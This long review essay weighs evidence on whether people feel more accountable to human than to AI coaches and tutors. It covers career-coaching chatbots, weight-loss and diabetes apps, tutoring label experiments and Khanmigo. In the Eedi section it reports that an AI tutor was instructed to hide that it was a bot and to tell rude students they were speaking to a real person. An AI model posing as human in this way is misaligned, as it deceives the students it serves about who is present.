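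This would take a large sample because the 23-second drop among paid volunteers in Abel and colleagues' experiment is small (about d = 0.14). Detecting it reliably would take about 800 people with a human judge and 800 with an AI, or 3,200 across the versions with and without rewards. Organizations could use the result to decide how to restore effort. Showing people how well the AI judges could work if accuracy is what matters to them, but if approval matters, they may work harder only if a person reads what they write.

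## AI coaches for career goals and weight loss

The writing experiments required only a few minutes of effort, whereas people with a coach work toward their own goals for weeks or months, mostly when nobody is watching. AI coaches can help people do this and can make them feel somewhat more accountable, but it is much less clear that they help because people feel accountable. Comparisons of AI and human coaches have produced conflicting results.

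### Leon, an AI career coach

Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to one of three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. One group typed in three goals. Another group first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their work history, their priorities and what energizes them. The third group covered the same topics in a text conversation with "Leon," a coach powered by the language model Claude Sonnet. These conversations lasted about 22 minutes on average. Leon asked follow-up questions, helped people word their goals and invited them to check in later.

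Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress. The table shows averages on seven-point scales for the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| | No support | Questionnaire | Leon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Felt accountability at first session (inferred from the paper's other figures) | 3.13 | 3.44 | 3.95 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

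Leon's users reported more progress than people with no support (d = 0.33), but hardly more than people who had answered the questionnaire (d = 0.08, p = 0.54). They also felt more accountable at first than people with no support (d = 0.68) or the questionnaire group (d = 0.43).

Leon's users did not feel strongly accountable, however. Participants rated how much they agreed, for example, that the goal-setting system would hold them to their goal. Leon's users averaged just under 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical user neither agreed nor disagreed. After two weeks, their lead over the questionnaire group had almost disappeared (d = 0.09).

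Schimpf and colleagues argue that Leon's main advantage over the questionnaire was accountability. Leon's users felt 0.51 points more accountable than the questionnaire group, and among people in the same group, each extra point of felt accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. Their mediation analysis multiplies these two numbers to estimate that Leon increased progress by 0.15 points by making people feel more accountable (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31).

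But Leon's total lead over the questionnaire was only 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance, so there may be no advantage for accountability to explain. The 0.29 is also just a correlation. People who felt more accountable were much more likely to say they would recommend the system to a friend (r = 0.50), and willingness to recommend it predicted progress better (r = 0.30) than felt accountability did (r = 0.19). Some people may simply have left the first session feeling good about their goals and rated everything highly.

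The comparison with the no-support group is also hard to reconcile with the accountability explanation. Leon raised felt accountability by about 0.8 points relative to that group. If each of those points added 0.29 points of progress, accountability would explain more than half of Leon's 0.43-point lead in progress. But accountability had no significant indirect effect, and 0.39 points of the lead remained after controlling for it and for how well the goals matched people's own values.

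Leon may have helped by improving people's goals. Another language model scored how specific each goal was from 0 to 4, without being told which group it came from. "Apply for three jobs by Friday" would score much higher than "find a new job." Leon's users averaged 2.04, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.75 for no support. When Schimpf and colleagues added specificity to the comparison with the questionnaire, its estimated contribution to progress (0.27) was about twice that of accountability (0.14). They had not planned this analysis, and the estimate for specificity is very imprecise, but the result suggests that good advice could matter at least as much as feeling answerable.

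Uneven dropout makes the comparison with the questionnaire less reliable. Of the 84 people who quit during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is. About 40% of the goals chosen by Leon's users also had nothing to do with careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group, because Leon let people pursue fitness or savings if those mattered more to them.

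The trial also cannot show who people felt accountable to. It had two sessions, so participants in every group may have expected the researchers to ask about their goals. And because participants reported their own progress, those who felt accountable to Leon may have exaggerated it.

### Chatbots and human coaches

Two sets of trials have compared chatbots with professional human coaches, using much the same measure of success. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, found that a chatbot and human coaches did about equally well. They combined two separate ten-month trials with students at a UK business school. In the first, which began in 2017, 105 students had six monthly video sessions with a human coach and 105 had no coach. In the second, which began in 2019, 134 students could use a chatbot called Vici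 and another 134 had no coach.

Vici followed a script in which it asked whether a goal was important and feasible, got the student to commit to specific actions, and asked about progress and obstacles at later check-ins. Students in both trials regularly rated how far they had achieved two goals and how difficult the goals were. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score, which averaged about 27 at the start. The table shows how much it rose.

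| Group | After six months of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Human coach | +13.6 | +13.5 |
| No coach (first trial) | +7.5 | +11.8 |
| Vici | +13.3 | +15.1 |
| No coach (second trial) | +7.4 | +7.8 |

After six months, students with a human coach or Vici had gained about 6 points more than students without a coach. Three months later, the human-coached students' lead had shrunk to under 2 points, mostly because the students without a coach had caught up. The Vici users' lead had grown to about 7 points. The human coaching had ended by then, but students could still use Vici.

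Terblanche and colleagues suggest that Vici's consistency made up for its lack of intelligence. It always asked about progress and kept a record, whereas a human coach might forget. If they are right, a scripted program can do much of what is needed to hold someone to a goal.

The match between Vici and the human coaches is less certain than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign students between them. Half of the second trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The analysis included only students who completed all eight surveys, which was 90% of those with a human coach but only 56% of those with Vici. Just as many students without a coach dropped out of the Vici trial, so dislike of Vici doesn't seem to explain its lower completion rate. But students with a human coach had to attend all six sessions to stay in the study, which would have removed some of the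 least committed.

de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, did assign people at random between the two. Their participants were 114 managers and project leaders, nearly all at one international education company. For a month, 38 had a weekly hour-long video call with an experienced coach, and 37 were asked to spend an hour a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp. The other 39 waited for a human coach.

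At the end of the month, managers with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65% on average, compared with 50% for those still waiting (d = 0.63). Managers with the chatbot rated theirs at 55%, which was not significantly higher than the waiting group's rating (d = 0.20). The results for a second goal were similar (d = 0.75 for human coaches and 0.22 for the chatbot).

De Haan and colleagues compared each kind of coach with waiting, but didn't directly compare the two kinds. Their published averages imply that human coaches beat the chatbot by about d = 0.4 on the first goal, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1), and by about d = 0.5 on the second, which probably isn't (p ≈ 0.03).

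### Why the coaching results differ

Vici, the chatbot that did well with students, was less advanced than the one that did poorly with managers. Vici only followed a script, while the managers' chatbot used a language model to tailor its questions. Better technology therefore cannot explain Vici's better results. The tasks were also similar, since both chatbots focused on goals that people had chosen for themselves.

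The chatbot and the human coaches differed most in how much managers used them. Twelve of the 37 managers assigned to the chatbot used it little or not at all, while only one of the 38 assigned to a human coach did not take up the coaching. Among managers who used the chatbot, the estimated benefit for the first goal doubled to d = 0.42, but it was still not significant. These managers may have been more motivated to begin with, so the true effect of using the chatbot could be smaller.

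Time may also matter. In the student trials, the students coached by humans or by Vici were not ahead of the two uncoached groups after one month, and were clearly ahead only after six. The managers' human coaches gave four hours of coaching in a month, which may have been enough to produce quick results, while the chatbot's sessions averaged 18 minutes.

The two sets of results may not conflict. After six months, Vici's lead over no coach was roughly d = 0.3 to 0.4. The study of managers had so few participants that the true effect of their chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.65, a range that includes Vici's effect. The evidence that human coaches did better with managers is stronger than the evidence that the chatbot did nothing for them.

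Disappointment at getting a chatbot could also explain the results. The managers had volunteered for coaching and knew that some colleagues were getting a person. Four of those who gave up on the chatbot asked for a human coach instead. De Haan and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, citing an experiment by Barger (2025) with 81 students. Some students had a human coach, and others had a supposed AI coach that was really a human speaking through an avatar with a distorted voice. Believing the coach was an AI made no difference to how effective the coaching was.

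Barger's design comes closest to isolating what people feel they owe a human coach, because the two groups it compares both got human coaching. But with about 27 students in each of its three groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, around d = 0.76 or more. Believing that a coach is human could still have a substantial effect that the study missed.

The managers didn't feel they had much of a relationship with the chatbot. On a questionnaire about trust in the coach and agreement on goals, those with a human coach averaged 67, and those with the chatbot averaged 40. Managers who were still waiting and had no coach to rate averaged 35.

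All three groups also had some human accountability apart from the coaching. About 71% of the managers let the researchers send their goals to their bosses, who then rated their progress. A manager with the chatbot might have worked on a goal because the boss knew about it. This would have raised results in every group, leaving less room for a coach to improve them.

### The supportive accountability model

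Health researchers were interested in this problem long before language models, because people tend to abandon health websites and apps. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes a model of why people use these programs for longer when a human supports them.

According to the model, a user must expect to explain their actions to a human coach, and can do so by phone or email. The two should agree in advance on what the user will do and why. They should focus on actions, such as logging in or completing an exercise, rather than results such as weight, which people control less directly. The coach then monitors progress without threatening penalties.

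The coach must also seem legitimate, meaning the user willingly accepts the coach's influence. Mohr and colleagues say this depends on whether the coach seems expert, trustworthy and caring, and whether the user gets something in return, such as attention or help with a problem. If monitoring feels controlling, people may do less. A strong emotional bond with the coach makes accountability more effective. People who are already highly motivated may need no coach, and continued support could discourage them once they are managing well.

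An AI can easily meet some of these conditions. It can agree on a plan, check progress every day and demonstrate knowledge. It is less clear that people will see it as caring about them, or feel they owe it anything for its attention, since the AI gives up nothing by providing it.

Mohr and colleagues say that accountability requires another human. They cite studies in which automated reminders helped people stick with a program, but human support helped significantly more. Those studies show that human support works better, but they don't show that people can't feel accountable to a machine. Leon's users felt more accountable with no human in the conversation, so the requirement seems too strict, unless they felt accountable to the researchers.

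Mohr and colleagues described their model as a best guess that nobody had yet tested in a clinical program. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* (2014) reports a later trial that gave some users of a weight-loss website phone coaching based on the model. Coached users reported more accountability than uncoached ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and many people had dropped out. Both groups felt moderately accountable, perhaps because the website asked for weekly reports, gave tailored feedback and had a friendly tone. Taking part in a study may also have made them feel accountable.

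In *Does adding coaching calls into an online lifestyle intervention for cancer survivors* (2026), participants said that two calls from a coach increased their sense of accountability and support. But one coach made all the calls, so their responses may reflect that coach's skill.

### Adding a human to a weight-loss app

The largest comparison comes from HealthifyMe, an Indian weight-loss app. *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*, by Sridhar Narayanan, Anuj Kapoor and Puneet Manchanda, covers about 65,000 of its customers. Some had only an AI coach, which suggested goals and changes to diet and exercise, while others also had a human coach. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Can Coach You to Lose Weight*, customers with only the AI lost about 1.5% of their starting weight over three months, and those who also had a human coach lost 2.7%. For the average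 customer, that was a little under 3 pounds compared with about 5.

Customers chose their own plans, so those who wanted a human coach may have been more determined to lose weight. The researchers tried to correct for this by pairing customers on different plans who had similar goals and similar records of food, activity and weight. But matching can't correct for differences that aren't in the data, such as a frightening visit to the doctor that led a customer to choose a human coach.

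A hidden difference between the two groups of customers would need to be fairly large to explain the whole result. If determined customers lost 5% of their weight and everyone else lost 1%, whichever coach they had, determined customers would have to make up about 13% of the AI plan and 43% of the human plan to produce the actual averages. A gap that large seems unlikely to remain after good matching, but a smaller one could account for part of the human coaches' apparent benefit.

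Even if the coaches caused the entire difference, that would not show that accountability was the reason. Narayanan mentions accountability and empathy as possible reasons, and points out that a call with a person is harder to skip than a notification. Human coaches could also give more personalized advice.

A randomized trial avoids self-selection. Northwestern Medicine's *Tech Can't Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment* describes one, the SMART trial, in which 400 adults with obesity received a tracking app, a Wi-Fi scale and a Fitbit. From the start, half also had a human coach who saw their data and advised them remotely. The researchers checked everyone's weight after two, four and eight weeks, and gave extra help to anyone losing less than half a pound a week. For some of those who had started without one, this help included a coach.

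People who started with technology alone were less likely to have lost at least 5% of their weight after six months, although the researchers had expected early extra help to prevent this difference. About a quarter of that group lost 5% without extra help, which fits Mohr and colleagues' view that some people don't need a coach.

The technology in the SMART trial gave feedback but could not hold a conversation, so the trial is weak evidence of how a modern AI coach would do. It does show that a human coach can add something to automatic tracking. But because the coach both watched the data and gave advice, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from accountability and how much from the advice.

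### An AI-led diabetes prevention program

In another large trial, people did about as well without a human coach. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports on 368 overweight or obese American adults with prediabetes, meaning their blood sugar was high but not yet in the diabetic range. The researchers randomly referred each person to a year-long program led by either human coaches or an app called Sweetch.

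The human coaches met groups by video, weekly at first and then once or twice a month. Sweetch came with a digital scale and sent personalized messages about diet, exercise and weight, which it adjusted based on how the user responded. It had no human coaches and did not converse with users.

People succeeded if they stayed below the diabetic range and met at least one of three targets after a year: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with human coaches.

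Mathioudakis and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the app was "noninferior," which here meant less than 15 percentage points worse than the human program. The app easily met that standard, but 15 points is nearly half of the human coaches' success rate. The data are compatible with the app being up to about 8 points worse. For weight loss alone, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (2026) reports that 20.0% of people in the human program lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 16.9% of those with the app, a small difference that could be due to chance.

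The trial also had no group without a program, so similar results could mean that both programs worked or that neither did much. In earlier research, people who completed a human-led program were 58% less likely to develop diabetes, but only about half of those referred to human coaches in this trial completed their program.

More people started the app than the human-coached program (93% compared with 83%), and more completed it (64% compared with 50%). Assuming everyone who succeeded had started their program, 34% of people who started the app succeeded, compared with 39% of those who started with human coaches. The human program may have worked slightly better for the people who started it, or the people who made it to a first group session may have been more motivated than the average app user.

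Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) says that the research team did not encourage either group to use its program. But both groups wore an activity monitor for a week each month and saw researchers after six and twelve months. Knowing that a person would weigh them may have motivated both groups.

### Whether the app worked by making people feel accountable

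People with human coaches were much more satisfied. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human group would have preferred the automated program. The app group still did about as well, so it seems a program can work even if people don't like it.

Users gave tracking the most credit. For *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026), Lalani, Siew and colleagues surveyed 128 people from the app group. Half agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals and 47% said the same of weight tracking, but only 29% said so of the personalized messages, the part of the app most like a coach. Most were neutral or negative about the leaderboard, which ranked them against other users.

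This suggests the app worked mainly by helping people monitor themselves, not by making them feel answerable to an AI. The survey is weak evidence for that, because people often don't know what changed their behavior. But the explanation fits Harkin and colleagues' finding that monitoring progress helps somewhat even when people keep the results to themselves.

People who used the app most were also more likely to succeed, with 2.6 times the odds of those who used it least. The same pattern appeared among the students using Vici. Neither result shows that more contact with an AI coach helps, because motivated people may use a coach more, and people who are already losing weight may enjoy opening an app that shows their progress. *Personalization of Training and Weight Reduction Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same warning about other AI health coaches.

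Tracking seems less useful in the SMART trial, where people did worse with tracking alone, than in the diabetes trial, probably because the two trials made different comparisons. The SMART trial added an individual coach to the tracking technology, as HealthifyMe did with its AI. The diabetes trial compared an app with a group program that many people did not finish. A human coach could improve on a good app even if the app does as well as a typical human-led program.

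### Turning up for a person

Much of what human coaches add may come from appointments. Nearly all the managers offered video calls with a human coach took up their coaching, while a third of those given the chatbot barely used it. Someone who attends because it would feel rude to keep a coach waiting is responding to accountability, even if it affects only their attendance. They then receive advice and encouragement that someone who ignores a chatbot misses.

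In the diabetes trial, appointments seem to have had the opposite effect. People took a median of 26 days to start the human program, compared with about 11 for the app, and the researchers consider scheduling a major obstacle. The human program also met in groups, and people may feel less obliged to attend a session that can go on without them than a call with a coach who has set aside an hour for them alone.

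The AI coaches in these studies used text and notifications, which are easy to ignore. A voice AI could call at an agreed time and ask the next day about any call the person missed. Calls would give people the structure of an appointment, but they would know that missing one wasted nobody's time. If they answered the AI less often than a human coach who gave the same advice on the same schedule, a likely reason would be that they felt obligated to the human.

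## The same tutor, labelled human or AI

Human coaches and chatbots differ in so many ways that most coaching trials cannot show how much the results depend on people knowing which one they have. Barger's small experiment was an exception, because some students thought their human coach was an AI. A few experiments on tutoring and feedback take the same approach, but they give only weak evidence that students work harder for someone they believe is human, partly because many students don't believe what they're told about who is helping them.

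### What changing the label does

Randomly assigning labels to the same feedback isolates the effect of what students believe about its source, but most comparisons of AI and human feedback don't do this. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in performance (g = 0.25 in favor of AI, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60) or in what students thought of the feedback (g = 0.20 in favor of humans, −0.27 to 0.67). But the content of the feedback differed too, so students could have worked less hard for an AI and still done as well because its advice was more detailed. Differences in content can also favor humans. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) cites a programming course in which students improved more with an instructor's feedback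 than with GPT-4's, although they didn't know who had written it.

To keep the content the same, researchers usually have to deceive someone. They can have an AI write everything and tell some students that a person wrote it, or have a person write everything and tell some students that an AI did. Students who see through the deception make any effect harder to detect. If the human label makes students who believe it study ten minutes longer and doesn't affect the rest, and only half the group believes it, the group's average rises by five minutes. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. Students who feel lied to may also stop trying, which could completely hide a real benefit.

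### Feedback on a coding tutorial

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) paid 148 people, none of them advanced programmers, to work through a four-part online tutorial on making pictures with code. After each part, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 commented on their work. Two groups received comments labelled as coming from an AI, one after 5 seconds and the other after 60. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but Morris and Maes told them that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code.

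The second group controls for waiting time, because human feedback normally takes longer than AI feedback and the wait itself could change how people work. People who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback wrote more complex code than those who waited 5 seconds (d = 0.55, p = 0.008), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. They did not spend significantly longer on the task.

With the delay held constant, people who believed their tutor was a human teaching assistant spent 28% longer on each part than people told it was an AI (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). This result misses the stricter threshold of p = 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing five measures of behavior. Those who believed the tutor was human did not write significantly longer or more complex code, or rate the feedback as significantly more helpful.

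However, 23 of the 50 people in the third group did not believe a human was involved. These 23 spent less time on the task than people who knew they were dealing with an AI (d = 0.70), and they wrote shorter and simpler code.

| Label (all with a 60-second delay) | People | Seconds per part |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49 | 741 |
| Human, believed or unsure | 27 | 948 |
| Human, not believed | 23 | about 500 |
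| Human, everyone | 50 | about 745 |

The last two figures are inferred from the published effect sizes. They suggest that the human label made almost no difference to the group as a whole.

### Why believers are not a fair comparison

People decided for themselves whether to believe the human label, so excluding those who didn't undermines the randomization, as it did in Sutskova and colleagues' virtual reality experiment. The figures in the table show how much this could matter. Suppose the label had no effect, and each group was 54% people who trust what researchers tell them and spend 948 seconds on each part, and 46% people who are suspicious and spend about 500. Both groups would then average about 745 seconds, which is close to the actual averages. Removing the suspicious people from only the human-label group would create a gap of about 200 seconds, even though the label had no effect.

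The same averages could also arise if the label helped believers and hurt disbelievers by amounts that cancelled out. Morris and Maes favor something like this, and point out that the two subgroups were similar in coding experience, use of AI, attitudes, age and sex. But the subgroups had only 27 and 23 people, so the study could reliably detect only large differences between them (around d = 0.8). It also did not measure conscientiousness or general trust, which seem more likely to affect both belief and effort than the traits it did measure.

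Effort may also have affected belief in the label, because participants reported that belief only after finishing the tutorial. Those who had enjoyed it and worked hard may have been more inclined to think that a person had read their code. Participants who submitted only a few careless lines may have received comments that seemed automatic.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone they assigned to each label, whatever they believed. If the label affects only believers, dividing the difference between the groups by the share who believed gives the effect on believers. Here that is about 4 seconds divided by 0.54, or 7 seconds, rather than 207. The estimate is very rough, because with about 50 people per group, the true difference between the groups could plausibly be as large as 150 seconds in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that people work noticeably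 harder for a human, but it is much weaker evidence for this than the comparison with believers suggests.

### Whether people felt watched

Believers, disbelievers and both AI groups gave similar answers when Morris and Maes asked whether someone had been paying attention to their work, whether they had expected it to be judged, and whether being watched or evaluated had made them try harder. If people worked longer for the teaching assistant because they felt watched, the believers should have reported this more than the other groups. The groups also did not differ in how much they wanted to show the reviewer appreciation, which might have been a sign of obligation.

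This is evidence against surveillance as the reason believers worked longer, but it is limited because Morris and Maes used single questions and small groups. Everyone had also received detailed comments on their own code and was working for researchers who would see it, so people may have felt watched whether the tutor was labelled human or AI. Believers did want to make a good impression more than disbelievers did (d = 0.67, p = 0.023), which may partly explain their longer hours.

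Morris and Maes think relatedness is a better explanation, meaning that people enjoyed the work more because they thought another person valued it. Believers reported more interest in the tasks than disbelievers, and agreed more strongly that they would have made the same effort with nobody reviewing their code (4.1 compared with 3.0 on a five-point scale). If they were right about themselves, accountability had little to do with how long they worked. But generally diligent people would give the same answer, so believers may have been harder workers to begin with.

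### One human tutor under two labels

Vu and colleagues used the opposite deception. Twenty-seven computer science students each had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour to practice explaining short pieces of code in plain English. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher typed in both sessions. To explain the AI's slow replies, they said they had added a delay to allow time for reflection.

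Because every student experienced both labels, differences between students could not distort the comparison. The table shows the median ratings.

| | Maximum score | Human label | AI label | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |
| Support for autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |

None of these differences is significant at p < 0.0125, the threshold after correcting for the four tests. The difference in relatedness is still the most plausible, because it matches the interviews, in which eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them or connect with them. Much of the gap in relatedness came from responses to the statement "The tutor cares about me."

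Some students also said they worked harder for the human. One said that knowing a human was there created "more pressure to like try harder," and another felt more pressure to get things right. Four students found the human more motivating. But Vu and colleagues did not report whether students actually put in more effort when the tutor was labelled human. Interview questions that ask people to compare two tutors also encourage them to find differences.

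Vu and colleagues also did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students thought the human tutor sounded like an AI. For the first ten students, the tutor knew which role they were playing and could have behaved differently, although an analysis of the chat logs found no clear sign of this. The ratings could therefore understate or overstate the effect of believing that a tutor is human.

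Other studies disagree about how labels affect people's opinions of feedback. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) reports that when AI-written messages were randomly labelled, 73% of participants preferred the one labelled as a teacher's. Vu and colleagues cite work by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people trusted the supposed AI source more than the human one. Such ratings are weak evidence about effort, since a student can trust a source without wanting to impress it.

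### The cost of being judged by a person

Being answerable to a human can also hinder learning. Five students in Vu and colleagues' study felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One said of the AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Another did not want to overwhelm the human with questions, but was comfortable sending the AI several messages at once. Students who hide their confusion to avoid looking stupid are harder for a tutor to help. Rudolphina's *AI and learning*, an article from the University of Vienna, suggests that learners who fear a bad assessment from an instructor may accept feedback from an AI more readily, though that feedback may also motivate them less.

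An older experiment found a pattern like this in students' work. Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, had 464 psychology students write an essay for their course and revise it a week later. One group received detailed comments that seemed to come from their instructor, another received equivalent comments that seemed to come from a computer, and a third received none. Both sets of comments actually combined the output of scoring software with remarks written by people. Within each of the three groups, some students also saw the grade for their first draft.

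Comments improved the revised essays considerably. Students who received them scored about 81 out of 100, compared with 75 for those who did not. Whether the comments seemed to come from the instructor or the computer made no difference overall, but the effect of the grade depended on its apparent source. The table shows scores on the revised essay, adjusted for the quality of the first draft.

| | Instructor, no grade | Instructor, grade | Computer, no grade | Computer, grade |
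|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 82.7 | 79.6 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Students with the weakest drafts | 77.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 75.5 |

Seeing a grade from the instructor lowered scores by about 3 points, while seeing one from the computer hardly changed them. This difference is somewhat unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03, inferred from the published averages). Among students with weak drafts, the instructor's grade lowered scores by 5 points, and the computer's raised them by 3. Those figures are much less certain because each group had only about 20 such students.

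Students did best when they received the instructor's comments without a grade. This suggests that a human reader may help while students are improving a draft, as long as the reader has not just graded it.

The experiment doesn't confirm that fear of judgment explains the result, though it is a plausible explanation. Students who saw a grade felt worse than those who didn't, and this didn't depend on whether the grade seemed to come from the instructor or the computer. The labels also came with small changes in wording and appearance. The supposed instructor used students' first names and appeared as a cartoon professor, while the computer was impersonal. Students in both groups were revising the essay for the same course, so even those who got the computer's comments still had a person to do well for.

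Together, these studies suggest that schools could use AI for early practice, when students need to make mistakes and ask basic questions, and have teachers respond to later drafts, though none of the experiments tested that arrangement.

### AI-written messages from a human tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in British schools with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The trial did the reverse of a label experiment by keeping the apparent tutor the same and changing who wrote the messages. When students assigned to tutoring got a question wrong, a chat with a tutor usually opened. In some sessions, a qualified teacher wrote every message. In others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

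The chat window looked the same in both kinds of session. Eedi instructed the model not to let students know it was a bot, and gave it sample replies to rude students, such as a reminder that they were speaking to a real person and a warning that the tutor would tell their teacher. When students agreed to take part, the researchers told them that tutors might use AI support, but students could not tell which sessions used it.

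Teachers approved 76.4% of the AI's drafts with at most a tiny edit. After a session with AI-drafted messages, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a teacher alone. The difference of 5.5 percentage points could be due to chance (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). Eedi's *AI in Education #7* describes this as a small first study and suggests that the AI did well because it kept asking students to explain their reasoning, whereas the teachers tended to fix the mistake quickly.

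This is good evidence that an AI can write tutoring messages about as well as experienced teachers. It doesn't show that students will work as hard for an AI, because a teacher read their replies in both types of session and students had the same reasons to behave well. A school that removed the teacher and told students they were talking to a machine might get the same results or worse ones. To find out, the trial would have needed another group that received the same approved messages, openly labelled as coming from an AI. Eedi's follow-up trial, with 1,200 students, compares written hints, human tutors and two versions of an AI tutor, but as Eedi describes it, no two groups differ only in the label.

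The trial also shows how hard it can be to keep AI-written messages believable. About a fifth of the teachers' edits changed a draft's tone or personality, and one teacher said the model's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that students noticed. Teachers who use AI to draft comments under their own names face the same risk. Morris and Maes advise labelling AI feedback honestly when students would doubt that a person wrote it. There are good reasons to be honest with students anyway, but the evidence that they work harder if they believe a person wrote the feedback, and less if they doubt it, comes from a single flawed comparison.

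Students can also doubt that a real person is human, as Vu and colleagues' students did when they thought their human tutor sounded scripted. If human attention motivates students only when they believe it is human, teachers may increasingly have to show that they are there. One of Eedi's tutors liked to greet students they had helped before, which the model could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. An AI with those records could greet students just as warmly, so such greetings may not convince them for long.

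## AI tutors in schools, with and without human support

The label experiments lasted a session or two and researchers were watching, whereas a student in school can ignore an AI tutor for months. In Jacobson's (2026) article *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a New Mexico teacher says, "Kids don't do their best for robots; kids do their best for people." Trials find that students use AI tutors very little unless a person builds them into the lesson. But students also neglected earlier software, so low use is weak evidence about whether they feel accountable to an AI.

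### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is an AI tutor on Khan Academy, a website where students practice mathematics and watch short lessons. It is designed to ask guiding questions rather than give answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test of Khanmigo over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were below grade level and already attended daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in small groups with a teacher or specialist. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without a conversational AI.

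Students in the Khanmigo grades practiced for about 30 minutes a week and gained about 0.06 SD more per year than the others. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.08 SD in the second, though this difference could be due to chance.

These gains are about what Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of the same website that found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the Tennessee trial practiced for about 10.8 hours in the second year, so at those rates they would gain between 0.05 and 0.09 SD. The AI may have contributed a little to the actual gain of 0.08 SD, particularly since many of the comparison students had software of their own, but Khan Academy practice alone could explain it.

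The tutor could not have contributed much, because students rarely talked to it. Oreopoulos and Low matched message records to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) tried the tutor at some point. On two out of three practice days, though, the median student sent it nothing. Even in sessions that included a mistake, that student contacted it just 17% of the time. Most of the messages took little thought:

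| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk," requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Jokes, small talk and other off-task messages | 9.3% |

The short answers may show that students made little effort, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will naturally get many short answers.

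In the Khanmigo grades, students who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. Chatting more with Khanmigo was not linked to greater improvement once the researchers took skills into account. This is only a correlation, but it also suggests that practice produced most of the gains.

A teacher was in the room during these sessions and could follow students' progress on a dashboard, so students had a person to answer to if they didn't practice. They did practice, but they mostly didn't talk to Khanmigo, which was optional. Students may work for people and not for machines, but the result fits equally well with the idea that they do what is compulsory and skip what is optional.

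### Sal Khan's reading and the redesign

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger number from the same trial, 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year.

Oreopoulos and Low did not isolate those students. Doing so would have biased the comparison, because students leave the program when their scores improve. Instead, they divided the average effect on everyone they had assigned to Khan Academy that year, 0.084 SD, by the share of the year that group spent in the program, about 60%. This assumes that the practice stopped helping students once they left. If it kept helping them, 0.14 SD is too high.

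Khan is right that the comparison group was hard to outperform, since most of the schools already used similar software. But neither 0.08 nor 0.14 measures what the AI tutor added, because the students who got Khanmigo also got Khan Academy's exercises.

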